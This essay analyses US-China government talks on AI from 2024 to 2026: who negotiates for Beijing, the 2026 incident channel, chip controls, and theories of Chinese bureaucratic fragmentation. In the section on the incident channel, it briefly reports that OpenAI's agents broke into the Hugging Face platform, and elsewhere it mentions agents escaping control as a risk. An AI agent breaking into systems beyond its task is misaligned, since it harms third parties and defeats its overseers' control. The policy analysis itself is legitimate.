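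Nuclear weapons are also a subject on which only China's leader could have given permission. Beran told the Hoover Institution (2026) that China's system is very centralised, but different agencies have authority over different issues. A vice premier in charge of the economy, for example, would not even recommend where the armed forces should be. The foreign minister could negotiate a sentence about nuclear weapons, but he needed approval from someone who could speak for the Central Military Commission (CMC).

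The statement is weaker evidence that Xi can change what the Chinese system does. Sullivan himself said there was no imminent risk of either country giving AI control of its nuclear weapons. If the PLA had no such plans, Xi could make the promise without requiring the PLA to give anything up.

Xi's part is also hard to separate from that of the officials. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement, and the presidents presented the statement as building on their governments' dialogue. Without the year of work by Sullivan and Wang, the presidents would have had no text to approve. Beran says that a big announcement from a meeting with Xi requires several rounds of negotiation beforehand, with named negotiators and some leverage.

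### What Xi's word does inside the system

The Woodside agreement on fentanyl is a better test of Xi's power. Chinese companies sold the chemicals that criminals in Mexico used to make the drug, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Stopping the sales required work from several parts of the Chinese bureaucracy, and Beran says very few of them had any incentive to help the United States.

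China sent a notice to its whole chemical industry, warning that companies could face criminal charges. By late January 2024 it had shut down a number of sellers, according to the White House, and American officials were seizing fewer of these chemicals at some airports. By the time of the Lima meeting, China had also imposed controls on 55 dangerous drugs and ingredients and made arrests. Beran credits the agreement with helping to reduce deaths in 2023 and 2024. The presidents reached it in mid-November 2023, so it can have had little effect on that year's deaths, and deaths may have fallen for other reasons too. But the Chinese agencies clearly did things they had not been doing before.

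Even here, Xi needed more than a request from Biden before he acted. The Americans persuaded other countries, including Mexico, to raise the same complaint. Senator Chuck Schumer and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, brought it up on visits to China. Chinese officials wanted public credit for helping, and the Americans agreed to give it once they saw results.

A promise from Xi also protects the officials who carry it out. The ministry's account of the Bangkok meeting, *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), describes the talks as partly about implementing the "common understandings" of the two heads of state. An official who uses this phrase is following instructions, and a colleague who objects has to explain why Xi's promise should wait. Without such a promise, a regulator who helped Americans with a sensitive subject would be taking a personal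 risk.

The agreements Xi backed took effect at different speeds. Military contacts resumed first, and the two countries' top generals spoke five weeks after the summit. The working group on drugs was due to start after 11 weeks, and the AI talks began after six months. Soldiers and police could return to channels they had used before, while the AI officials had to agree on an agenda and decide whom to send.

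They also had to decide the purpose of the talks, because Biden and Xi had said only that talks should happen. Beran observes that the Chinese leadership usually wants a summit to look good, while Americans want concrete results. Xi's promise to talk about AI satisfied his side as soon as he made it. The Americans still needed Chinese officials who could hold useful discussions, and the presidents had not decided who those officials would be.

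The Lima statement left even more to officials. Someone in the PLA would have to decide whether a program that ranks targets is part of the "decision" to use nuclear weapons. Someone would also have to tell the designers of command systems what they may no longer build, and the CMC would have to put these limits into orders. China has not published any such order and probably would not publish one about its nuclear forces. Two leaders are unlikely to settle such details. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Beran said that Trump and Xi would not discuss the dangers of language models at length and reach an understanding.

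### Promises that lapse, and treaties without a summit

A leader's promise can fade after a summit. Xi and Biden agreed at Woodside to hold AI talks, which took place only once while Biden was president, and Xi's 2015 promise on commercial hacking held for perhaps three years. It was mainly the United States that lost interest in the AI talks. Beran says that Chinese negotiators always arrived with records of every past meeting, while American diplomats and administrations changed so often that they lacked this background. An American election may therefore weaken a promise between leaders more than anything that happens in Beijing.

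China has also accepted much stricter obligations without a summit. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Diplomats from many countries had negotiated these treaties, and China joined them through its normal procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors to visit Chinese chemical plants, which is far more than anyone has agreed to for AI. Kuramitsu reported that compliance with the biological and chemical conventions was on the agenda when Chinese and American arms control officials met, without their presidents, in November 2023.

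All three treaties date from before Xi took power, when power was less concentrated. Xi would almost certainly have to approve a similar treaty on AI, since officials must now report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee. But he could do this in Beijing, after his diplomats, regulators and officers had argued over the text. That would probably work better than a summit for a rule as detailed as how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. A summit would be more useful for a promise that the PLA had to keep, because the American president could hear it from the one person who both commands the PLA and negotiates with foreigners.

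## The 2026 talks through the economic channel

A diplomat led the Chinese side at the AI talks in Geneva in 2024. When the two governments discussed AI again in 2026, the officials who negotiate tariffs handled it, under Vice Premier He Lifeng. He Lifeng oversees ministries and has direct access to Xi, so he should be able to promise more than the Foreign Ministry could.

### Looking for a counterpart

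Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, but they did not announce who would take part. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry described the outcome as a dialogue between the two governments and named no lead body, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had already chosen Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while Beijing had not chosen anyone. Liao Min, a Chinese vice-minister of finance, was reportedly involved, but he ranked well below Bessent, so he was probably helping to arrange the talks rather than preparing to lead them.

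Washington's choice of Bessent largely determined Beijing's choice of negotiator, because Bessent already dealt with He Lifeng on trade. An analysis published by Fudan University in May, citing Reuters, noted that the two trade teams were now doing most of the coordination on AI. It attributed this to the many rounds of tariff talks, which had given the teams a more regular and stable channel than most other officials had. It also predicted that the change would shift the agenda towards trade, with export controls and the governance of models as the main subjects.

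Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. In late July the two sides still had no date, place, agenda or list of participants, as Quartz reported. They hoped to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, and Beijing was still consulting its ministries about whom to send. The ministries may have been competing for seats, or the leadership may have been in no hurry before the visit.

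Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Trade negotiators would find even that hard to do alone. Someone from the CAC or its standards committee would have to explain which models Chinese rules cover and how officials measure what a model can do.

### New York, 20 September

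He Lifeng led a delegation to New York for the eighth round of trade talks and met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) describes the trade discussions and mentions only in its last sentence that the two sides also talked about AI.

Neither that report nor the Commerce Ministry's later statement names a Chinese AI official, so it is not publicly known whether any attended or which agencies sent them. More is known about the Geneva meeting, for which both governments listed the agencies present. Beijing had reportedly wanted technical engagement, but neither government has said publicly whether the Chinese side included anyone who tests models.

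The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, Bessent wanted to start on protocols so that both sides had a common view of the main risks. He mentioned non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace, and AI agents that escape control. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

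On 24 September the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) called the New York discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. It said China would stay in close touch with the Americans on follow-up work under it, Global Times reported. Four days later a Foreign Ministry spokesperson referred instead to "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels". He presented it as part of the overall relationship between the two countries and did not mention the trade talks, according to Xinhua.

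The two ministries' descriptions are compatible, since a dialogue between governments can take place during trade talks. Each spokesperson may just have been giving his own ministry's view. But the difference could affect who gets invited. If follow-up on AI is part of the trade mechanism, He Lifeng's team would normally prepare the next session and decide which regulators to bring. If the dialogue is separate, the Foreign Ministry, the NDRC and the CAC would all have a better claim to help run it.

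### The September texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the White House published the American list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which the table compares.

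| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
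| Lead bodies and staff | Not stated | Not stated |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. They differ most visibly in their name for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. Still, an official deciding at short notice whether a faulty customer-service agent was an "SI incident" could reasonably hesitate.

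The dialogue exists to "exchange views", which obliges neither government to change anything. The incident channel is the only new thing either side agreed to build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Trade is the fifth item on Xinhua's list of the leaders' results and AI is the seventh, so the list does not present the AI dialogue as part of the trade mechanism, regardless of what MOFCOM had said two days earlier. The military crisis memorandum appears separately after the eight items.

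In the list's item on trade, the two presidents "give instructions" for officials to carry out what their teams agreed. The item on AI has no such phrase. The omission alone doesn't show much, since the item on drugs also lacks the phrase and cooperation on drugs was already producing arrests. But a Chinese trade official seeking another ministry's help could cite an instruction from Xi, while an official working on the incident channel could cite only an agreement to set it up.

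### What the incident channel still lacks

Berkowitz reported that Bessent pushed for the channel in the talks before the summit. According to EconoTimes, Bessent later described it as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. This most naturally means that each government would report incidents involving its own country's models. It is unclear from the September texts whether the channel is also meant for warnings about the other country's models.

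A government can report its own incidents only after the companies tell it about them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in in September. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had noticed the attack and told US officials. China has the same problem because it has not yet carried out its plan to push developers to report incidents.

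Chinese commentators noticed that much remained unsettled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

The account made three suggestions. The first was a common way to classify and grade AI risks, since the two governments could not coordinate their responses if they disagreed about what a major risk was. The second was a set of rules for the channel, covering which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report. The third was a wider discussion that gave other countries a voice, which is close to the Foreign Ministry's usual position on the UN.

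The suggestion on reporting is surprisingly strict for a state-linked account. A penalty for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September texts, and neither government seems likely to accept one. The suggestion on grading would be easier to follow up, because TC260's framework already has five grades of risk. But someone who understood the framework would have to join He Lifeng's team.

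American experts had similar worries. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the governments had no shared criteria for when to send a warning or how to respond to one, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments might start by exchanging small amounts of nonsensitive technical information. EconoTimes reported both views on 17 November.

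### Did the November exchange take place?

On 23 October The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that the two governments were discussing whether cooperation on AI could be one of the results of Trump and Xi's meeting at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covers the trade talks and China's complaint about new American restrictions but does not mention AI. The three may well have discussed it, but the Chinese side chose not to mention AI publicly, even though the AI dialogue was due that month and He is the only senior Chinese official known to handle it.

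Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he specified testing before release and added a second subject, how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. The Chinese summary of the September agreement lists neither subject.

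Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both thought some guardrails were a good thing, "at least on a minimal level". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

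There is no public record that officials held the exchange planned for November. In an interview on 20 November, Bessent listed the results of the trip and spoke about the presidents' understanding on military AI, but AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions no separate session on AI. Four days later, a caption on Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. By early December, neither government had published a date, a list of participants or a summary.

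Officials may still have met quietly in Shenzhen, since Bessent was there, but if they did, it is not publicly known who attended for China. The governments could also decide to count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, although that would be a poor substitute for the technical talks Bessent had described. It is not publicly known who will staff the incident channel in either capital.

The trade side of the September agreement moved faster. The two governments had set up a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts on goods worth $30 billion from each country. Citing a Commerce Ministry statement, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the board first met by video on 13 November and that its working group on agriculture was due to hold its first meeting soon afterwards. The same Chinese vice premier was in charge of both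 trade and AI. But trade officials have negotiated tariffs for years and know which ministry has to change which rate, while the two sides still had to agree on what their AI talks were about.

### What a vice premier can bind

He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi both sit on the Politburo, so He Lifeng's advantage comes more from the ministries he can instruct than from his Party rank. He oversees trade and finance and still has close ties to the NDRC, which he used to run. The table shows how far this would help with promises the United States might want.

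| Promise | Who would carry it out | What He Lifeng could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop exports of dangerous AI tools | MOFCOM, with MOST | Order it, if the security agencies agreed |
| Write a common plan for AI policy | NDRC | Arrange it through people he knows well |
| Test frontier models before release | CAC, with TC260 | Ask Cai Qi, who outranks him, or go to Xi |
| Answer a warning at any hour | CAC, police and technical centres | Propose an office and find the money |
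| Limit AI in weapons | Central Military Commission | Nothing without Xi |

The first promise fits the talks best. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and in October MOFCOM proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious code. There is no sign that the proposal was part of a deal with Washington, and China had its own reasons for it. But He Lifeng, unlike the Foreign Ministry, could offer this kind of measure, because MOFCOM can write the rule and refuse a licence. The proposal would do less about open models, which it treats leniently and which criminals can download.

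He Lifeng has less of an advantage on model testing, because the CAC answers to Cai and an economic official cannot tell it what to put into its filing tests. He could still do more than a Foreign Ministry department head, because a vice premier can telephone Cai, while a department head would have to send a request up through several levels before anyone of Cai's rank saw it. His former colleagues at the NDRC already work with the CAC on AI rules, so they could also tell him beforehand what the regulator would accept.

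The more immediate weakness is a lack of technical knowledge. Trade negotiators know how to exchange concessions, but they cannot judge whether a test for biological misuse is any good. This would not matter much if He Lifeng led the dialogue and the CAC ran a working group under him, which is roughly what Sheehan recommends. The governments have not announced a working group for AI, though they have announced one for agriculture.

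Bessent has a similar problem, because the Commerce Department runs both the US government's testing centre and the chip controls. If He Lifeng asked for a joint test or more chips, Bessent would have to persuade Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The two had disagreed about chip restrictions, though Bessent played down the disagreement after Shenzhen and said everyone would follow the president's instructions.

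So each government has put forward an economic official who can reach his president but does not directly control what the other side most wants. The counterparts are still mismatched, though more evenly than in Geneva, and either man could reduce the mismatch by bringing the right colleagues.

### Chips at the same table

In 2024 the White House could refuse to discuss chips and tell the Chinese delegates that they had come to talk about safety. That is harder in the economic channel, which regularly deals with export restrictions. On 12 November a China Daily editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting exports of advanced technology to China. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies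 rent computing power.

Discussing the two subjects together might make a bargain possible. Washington could, for example, allow more chip sales if Beijing accepted limits on the release of dangerous models. But Bessent seems to have little to trade. He said that the H200, an older Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they were building their own chips. If he is right, permission to buy more H200s would not persuade Beijing to accept much, and Washington shows no sign of offering anything better. The Americans also could not easily check that China was keeping its side, which was the objection to such a deal in 2024.

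A quarrel over trade could also stop the talks on AI. The current tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and its future will probably depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy. Negotiators with a January deadline could leave AI for later.

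On the other hand, both governments badly want to keep their trade talks going. China suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan and has cancelled military meetings for similar reasons, but the Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after the new chip rules. An AI dialogue attached to the trade talks may therefore survive quarrels that would have ended one run by diplomats or soldiers. But if officials have no time for it, it might continue only as a line in a communiqué.

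### What the presidents added

The summits offer some support for the view that only Xi can commit China. The two presidents started the dialogue in May and formally agreed on it in September, and hardly anything became public in between. The September visit also gave officials a deadline. Without it, Beijing might have kept consulting its ministries into the winter.

Yet according to Bessent, the two sides had already agreed on 20 September, three days before Xi's visit began. If his account is accurate, Vice Premier He Lifeng accepted both the dialogue and the incident channel for China, and the presidents then confirmed them. He Lifeng almost certainly had Xi's approval, because no Chinese official would risk surprising Xi with an announcement during his state visit. So the episode doesn't show what He Lifeng could promise on his own authority, only that Xi can authorise a subordinate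 to settle a text, at least when it demands little of China. This agreement committed China to exchanging views and opening a line, and did not require any company to delay a model.

Bessent said the presidents themselves had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, a subject on which He Lifeng could have offered nothing. As far as is publicly known, they did not assign any officials to work out the details. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A trade delegation cannot explain it, and the PLA has no known part in the AI dialogue. Neither government has announced that the PLA will get one.

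## Whether the fragmentation is real or a tactic

Chinese negotiators have often been unable to promise what American officials wanted, and there are three plausible explanations. Chinese agencies may really be unable to bind one another, so nobody below Xi could have promised more. Beijing may deliberately send negotiators without authority, who can learn what the Americans want without committing China to anything. Or the leadership may not have wanted a deal, in which case a stronger delegation would have refused too.

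Washington would have to respond differently to each explanation. If the agencies are the problem, American negotiators should try to bring the right ones to the talks. If Beijing is sending weak delegates as a tactic, the negotiators could refuse to meet them. If the leadership doesn't want a deal, only a better offer or more pressure would help.

### Agencies that cannot bind one another

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the theory of fragmented authoritarianism in 1988. The reforms of the 1980s had made the fragmentation worse, according to the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's book. Leaders less often purged or demoted officials who had backed a losing proposal, so agencies argued harder for what they wanted. Many agencies and local governments also gained money from outside the central budget.

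Xi has undone much of what the reforms did. In *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, a December 2024 review of four books, Perry describes his aim as "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined Party gives its full loyalty to one leader. The Party has punished more than 4 million officials, and Xi has used commissions to settle disputes between agencies. But in one of the books, a biography, Alfred Chan finds that lower levels still evade central policies and that Xi has often complained about it. In another, Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung describe officials who make a show of complying. Frightened officials in a ministry might therefore accept an order on AI testing at once and hold meetings about it, but test very little.

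Military-civil fusion, Xi's policy of joining civilian industry with the armed forces, provides the best evidence that agencies stay divided even when he wants a result. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim 2021) uses it to test the theory. Xi made the policy a national strategy and in January 2017 created a commission for it, which he chairs. His predecessor had not managed to set up any body linking the government and the military for this purpose. Yet the measures adopted by the time Lim wrote suggested that the military, the NDRC and the agency that oversees state-owned companies still wanted different things.

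Lim did not think this was conclusive, partly because Xi might have avoided tight control to encourage local initiative. Reforming the defence industry is also much harder than ordering a chatbot company to run a test. Still, the case resembles military AI more closely than the economic projects behind the original theory do, because it required the ministries and the PLA to work together.

Some scholars keep the theory in a revised form. Brødsgaard writes of "integrated fragmentation", in which a strong Party-state holds the separate parts together. In *A political give and take*, an interview published by the Chinese business school CKGSB, scholars complain of a "massive gap" between specialists on China's internal politics and specialists in international relations. They also say that state authority is fragmenting in many countries besides China.

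### Negotiators with tied hands

The idea that weakness can help a negotiator comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagined someone buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Suppose the buyer sends an agent whose board of directors has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent gets a better price than the buyer could have got in person, because he cannot offer more.

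A Chinese delegate could use the same method. He might say that the Ministry of State Security will never let test results leave the country, and offer a description of the tests instead. If the Americans believed him and wanted an agreement badly enough, they would settle for the description.

Schelling's method works only if the other side can see that the negotiator is unable to concede. China's secrecy makes that difficult, because an American negotiator cannot look up what the Ministry of State Security has forbidden. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, adds that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to blame pressure at home than diplomats from a democracy do. An American who thinks Xi can overrule any ministry would tell the delegate to ask Xi. Schelling's method also risks stalemate, since the other side may have made itself unable to concede too.

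Sending a weak delegate to avoid commitments is a different and simpler tactic. It doesn't depend on what the Americans believe, because a delegate with no power to agree cannot be talked into agreeing. Putnam notes that a country might gain an advantage in hard bargaining by sending "a mere clerk", and that diplomats therefore have good reason to refuse a counterpart of lower rank.

In *Beyond Fragmentation*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick argue that Xi's leadership sets broad goals and lets ministries, companies and officers pursue them within unwritten limits. In their view, apparent inconsistency in Chinese foreign policy is often meant to disorient rivals. They point out that China has pursued some aims steadily, such as building islands in the South China Sea, which would be odd if its agencies were in chaos.

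This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the agencies do as they like, but it doesn't show that the inconsistencies were planned. Taylor and Garlick's own example is CEFC, a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic. After its senior figures faced accusations of corruption and failed to deliver promised investments, China replaced it with a state-owned company. The leadership was evidently correcting a failure, and it is hard to see what it would have gained by arranging one. If both consistent and inconsistent behaviour count as strategy, almost no evidence could prove the theory wrong.

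### Which deals both governments could accept

Putnam's article offers a way to compare the three explanations. He describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables, where the negotiator bargains with foreigners at one and with the people at home whose consent he needs at the other. Putnam calls the set of agreements that those people would approve the "win-set", and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

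Domestic consent to an agreement need not involve a parliament. Putnam mentions the Japanese military's special role in the ratification of a naval treaty in 1930. In China, the domestic negotiation would involve ministries, security agencies, Party leaders and, for weapons, the PLA.

Suppose the two governments discuss a compulsory wait between a developer submitting its safety tests and releasing a frontier model. The Americans want a long wait and think anything under 20 days is useless. The Chinese want a short one, and the longest they can accept depends on whose consent they need.

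| Whose consent China needs | Longest wait China accepts | Waits both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC | 40 days | 20 to 40 days |
| The CAC and the NDRC, which wants models in use quickly | 25 days | 20 to 25 days |
| The CAC, the NDRC and a third agency that fears falling behind | 15 days | None |

The NDRC's resistance helps China at first, because any deal must now be close to the short wait the NDRC prefers. When the third agency also resists, no deal is possible, even though the CAC and the NDRC would both have accepted 20 days.

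Suppose the Americans propose 30 days and the Chinese delegate says it is impossible. If the agencies really cannot bind one another, the NDRC has refused and the delegate is telling the truth. If he is using a tactic, Beijing would accept 40 days and he has invented the refusal. If the leadership doesn't want a deal, Xi would reject any number, even one every agency could accept. The Americans would hear the same answer in all three cases.

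Putnam gives President Woodrow Wilson as an example of a leader who blocked an agreement that others wanted. Perhaps 80% of the US Senate and public would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those too. Wilson refused them, and the treaty failed. Xi has far more power over Chinese agencies than Wilson had over the Senate, so his refusal would be at least as final.

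The same problem arises after a deal. Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its promise from one that cannot get its own people to carry it out. He warns that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, and that a government that chose to cheat may pretend it was unable to comply. The other side may also get a better offer by claiming to doubt that its counterpart can deliver, so American complaints about powerless Chinese delegates could be partly a bargaining move.

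### Checking the explanations against the record

Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| | Agencies cannot bind one another | Weak delegates are a tactic | The leadership has not wanted a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of delegates | Many agencies attend, and choosing a leader takes time | Beijing sends weak delegates even when stronger ones are available | Results stay the same whoever attends |
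| Speed once leaders want a result | Slow wherever several agencies must act together | Fast, because the missing powers were there all along | Fast |
| Behaviour after a deal | Agencies that had no part in it ignore it | China keeps the wording and uses the gaps | All agencies comply, or stop complying, as the leaders' interests change |

The choice of delegates points partly to divided agencies and partly to a tactic. China brought six bodies to Geneva in 2024, most of them with some responsibility for AI at home, which suggests they were there to do more than take notes. Beijing also spent much of the summer of 2026 consulting its ministries about whom to send to the new dialogue, as one would expect if they had to agree among themselves. The military's choices look like a tactic, though protocol and secrecy would explain them almost as well. When Lloyd Austin asked for a call with a general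 more powerful than the defence minister, the military offered him the minister, and it sent officers from its foreign affairs office to cyber talks.

China has sometimes acted quickly, which counts against the view that its agencies are helpless. Xi sent a powerful envoy to Washington in 2015 within weeks of reports that sanctions were coming, and the envoy settled most of a difficult text in a few days. After the Woodside summit, Chinese agencies acted on fentanyl although few of them had any reason to help Americans. But both cases mainly required the leadership to authorise action and the police or regulators to enforce rules on people they already supervised. An AI incident line would need engineers, diplomats and police to work together as they never have. Neither government has publicly named staff for one, so the delay in setting it up is weak evidence about China.

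The leadership's wishes seem to be the best explanation for how agencies behaved after deals, rather than whether the agencies took part in the talks. The PLA had no part in the 2015 promise on hacking but seems to have hacked less afterwards, while the Ministry of State Security attended the talks and later became the main suspect. The maritime rules fit the tactical explanation better, because they left out the coast guard and the militia, and Beijing has not told Washington that it has extended the rules to them.

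The leadership seems to decide whether China makes a promise at all, while divisions among the agencies affect how long it takes to settle the details and how well officials carry them out. There is less evidence that Beijing chooses weak delegates as a tactic, and most of it comes from military contacts. The leadership may still have been interested in an AI deal in 2024. Xi and Wang Yi had wanted a channel for emergencies, and the Americans had ruled out the subjects that mattered most to the Chinese side.

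### Divided authority in Washington

Asia Society argues that the United States has much the same problem. It says that to make and keep an agreement on frontier AI, a government must be able to test models, judge threats to national security, understand the effects on industry, coordinate diplomacy and reach the political leadership. Neither government has an institution that combines these abilities. When leaders endorse talks without such an institution, they get little more than a channel for talking.

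The American pieces are spread widely:

| American body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Bessent's access to Trump and his contacts with He Lifeng | Much experience of AI; enough staff |
| CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department | The government's largest pool of experts on testing frontier models | Power over releases |
| National Security Agency | Classified knowledge of hacking and political weight | An obvious place in early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
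| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy, and an ambition to lead on AI | A remit beyond cyber security |
| Energy Department | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024 | Responsibility for other AI risks |
| State Department | Arms control experience | Authority over companies |

Chinese officials could reasonably ask who speaks for Washington. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. A Chinese tester who had arranged to work with him would have needed a new counterpart within the week.

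The United States might also be unable to agree to the hypothetical waiting period. The executive order of June 2026 leaves government access before release voluntary, and some in the industry fear that even this could turn into a licensing system. If an American negotiator could not promise any compulsory wait, the talks would fail because of Washington, however flexible the NDRC was.

American negotiators have used such limits to their advantage. Putnam writes that during the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, they warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The warning was true, since the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote, and it also helped them bargain. A Chinese diplomat who cites resistance from the security ministries could be doing the same thing.

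A foreign negotiator can count likely votes in the US Senate, as Panama did, but nobody outside China's leadership can count the votes that matter in Beijing. American promises also have to survive elections. China's division may be partly Xi's own choice, since Asia Society thinks he has balanced AI responsibilities among senior leaders. The fragmentation would then be both real and deliberate, but its purpose would be to control his colleagues, and any effect on foreigners would be secondary.

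Asia Society blames bureaucracy only in part, and says that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental. Its claim that the Geneva talks lapsed mainly because generalists ran them is less convincing, since the incoming Trump administration was not interested in continuing them. The argument fits 2026 better, when both presidents have endorsed a dialogue but their officials have still not said who will run the incident line.

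### Unreliable Americans and restricted chips

Chinese scholars tend to see the main obstacles in Washington. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, lists political fragmentation in the United States, a hardline consensus on China and disagreements among American agencies. It warns that these may leave little room to carry out any agreement, which is almost exactly what Americans say about China.

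Scholars from three Chinese universities and an Alibaba researcher discussed a similar concern in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The programme notes describe expanding controls and insufficient mutual trust, and one topic was how dialogue could make policy more predictable. If Chinese leaders expect the next American president to drop an agreement, they have little reason to force a reluctant ministry to accept it. American unreliability could therefore cause what looks from Washington like Chinese fragmentation.

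Chip controls may be an even larger obstacle. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls them "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a pact on AI safety, Domino Theory reported in May 2026. He argues that the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States would give up little by bargaining over them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, believes Beijing sees America's desire for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap, and he would tighten the controls during talks.

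Anthropic also favours tighter controls. It argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products faster and test them less. Paul Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper talks on safety could survive the diplomatic damage. Bessent has claimed that China is willing to talk because it is behind, telling CNBC that the discussions would not be the same "if they were this far ahead of us".

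The events of 2026 do not fully fit either camp's view. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while the chip controls stayed in force, and Xi met Trump three days after Washington tightened them. So the controls do not prevent agreements in which China concedes little. They could easily prevent agreements that require larger concessions, because a promise to delay a frontier model would set China back further when it is already short of the chips to train the next one. In that case the leadership would have its own reasons to refuse, and a delegation full of engineers would not change its decision.

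According to the Fudan scholars, some American hawks suspect that Beijing uses talks to delay the separation of the two countries' technology sectors while China catches up. This would work only if Washington held back during the talks, but it kept adding restrictions. If Beijing is using this tactic, it has gained little time.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All three explanations can be true at once. Chinese agencies may have real disagreements that a delegate exaggerates for effect, and a leadership with little interest in a deal may see no reason to settle them. The explanations can also reinforce one another. A delegate with a narrow mandate brings home a vague report, so the leaders never learn what an agreement could offer and stay uninterested. Schelling doubted that an observer could often tell a deliberate tactic from an accidental one, and Chinese officials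 themselves may not always know which they are using.

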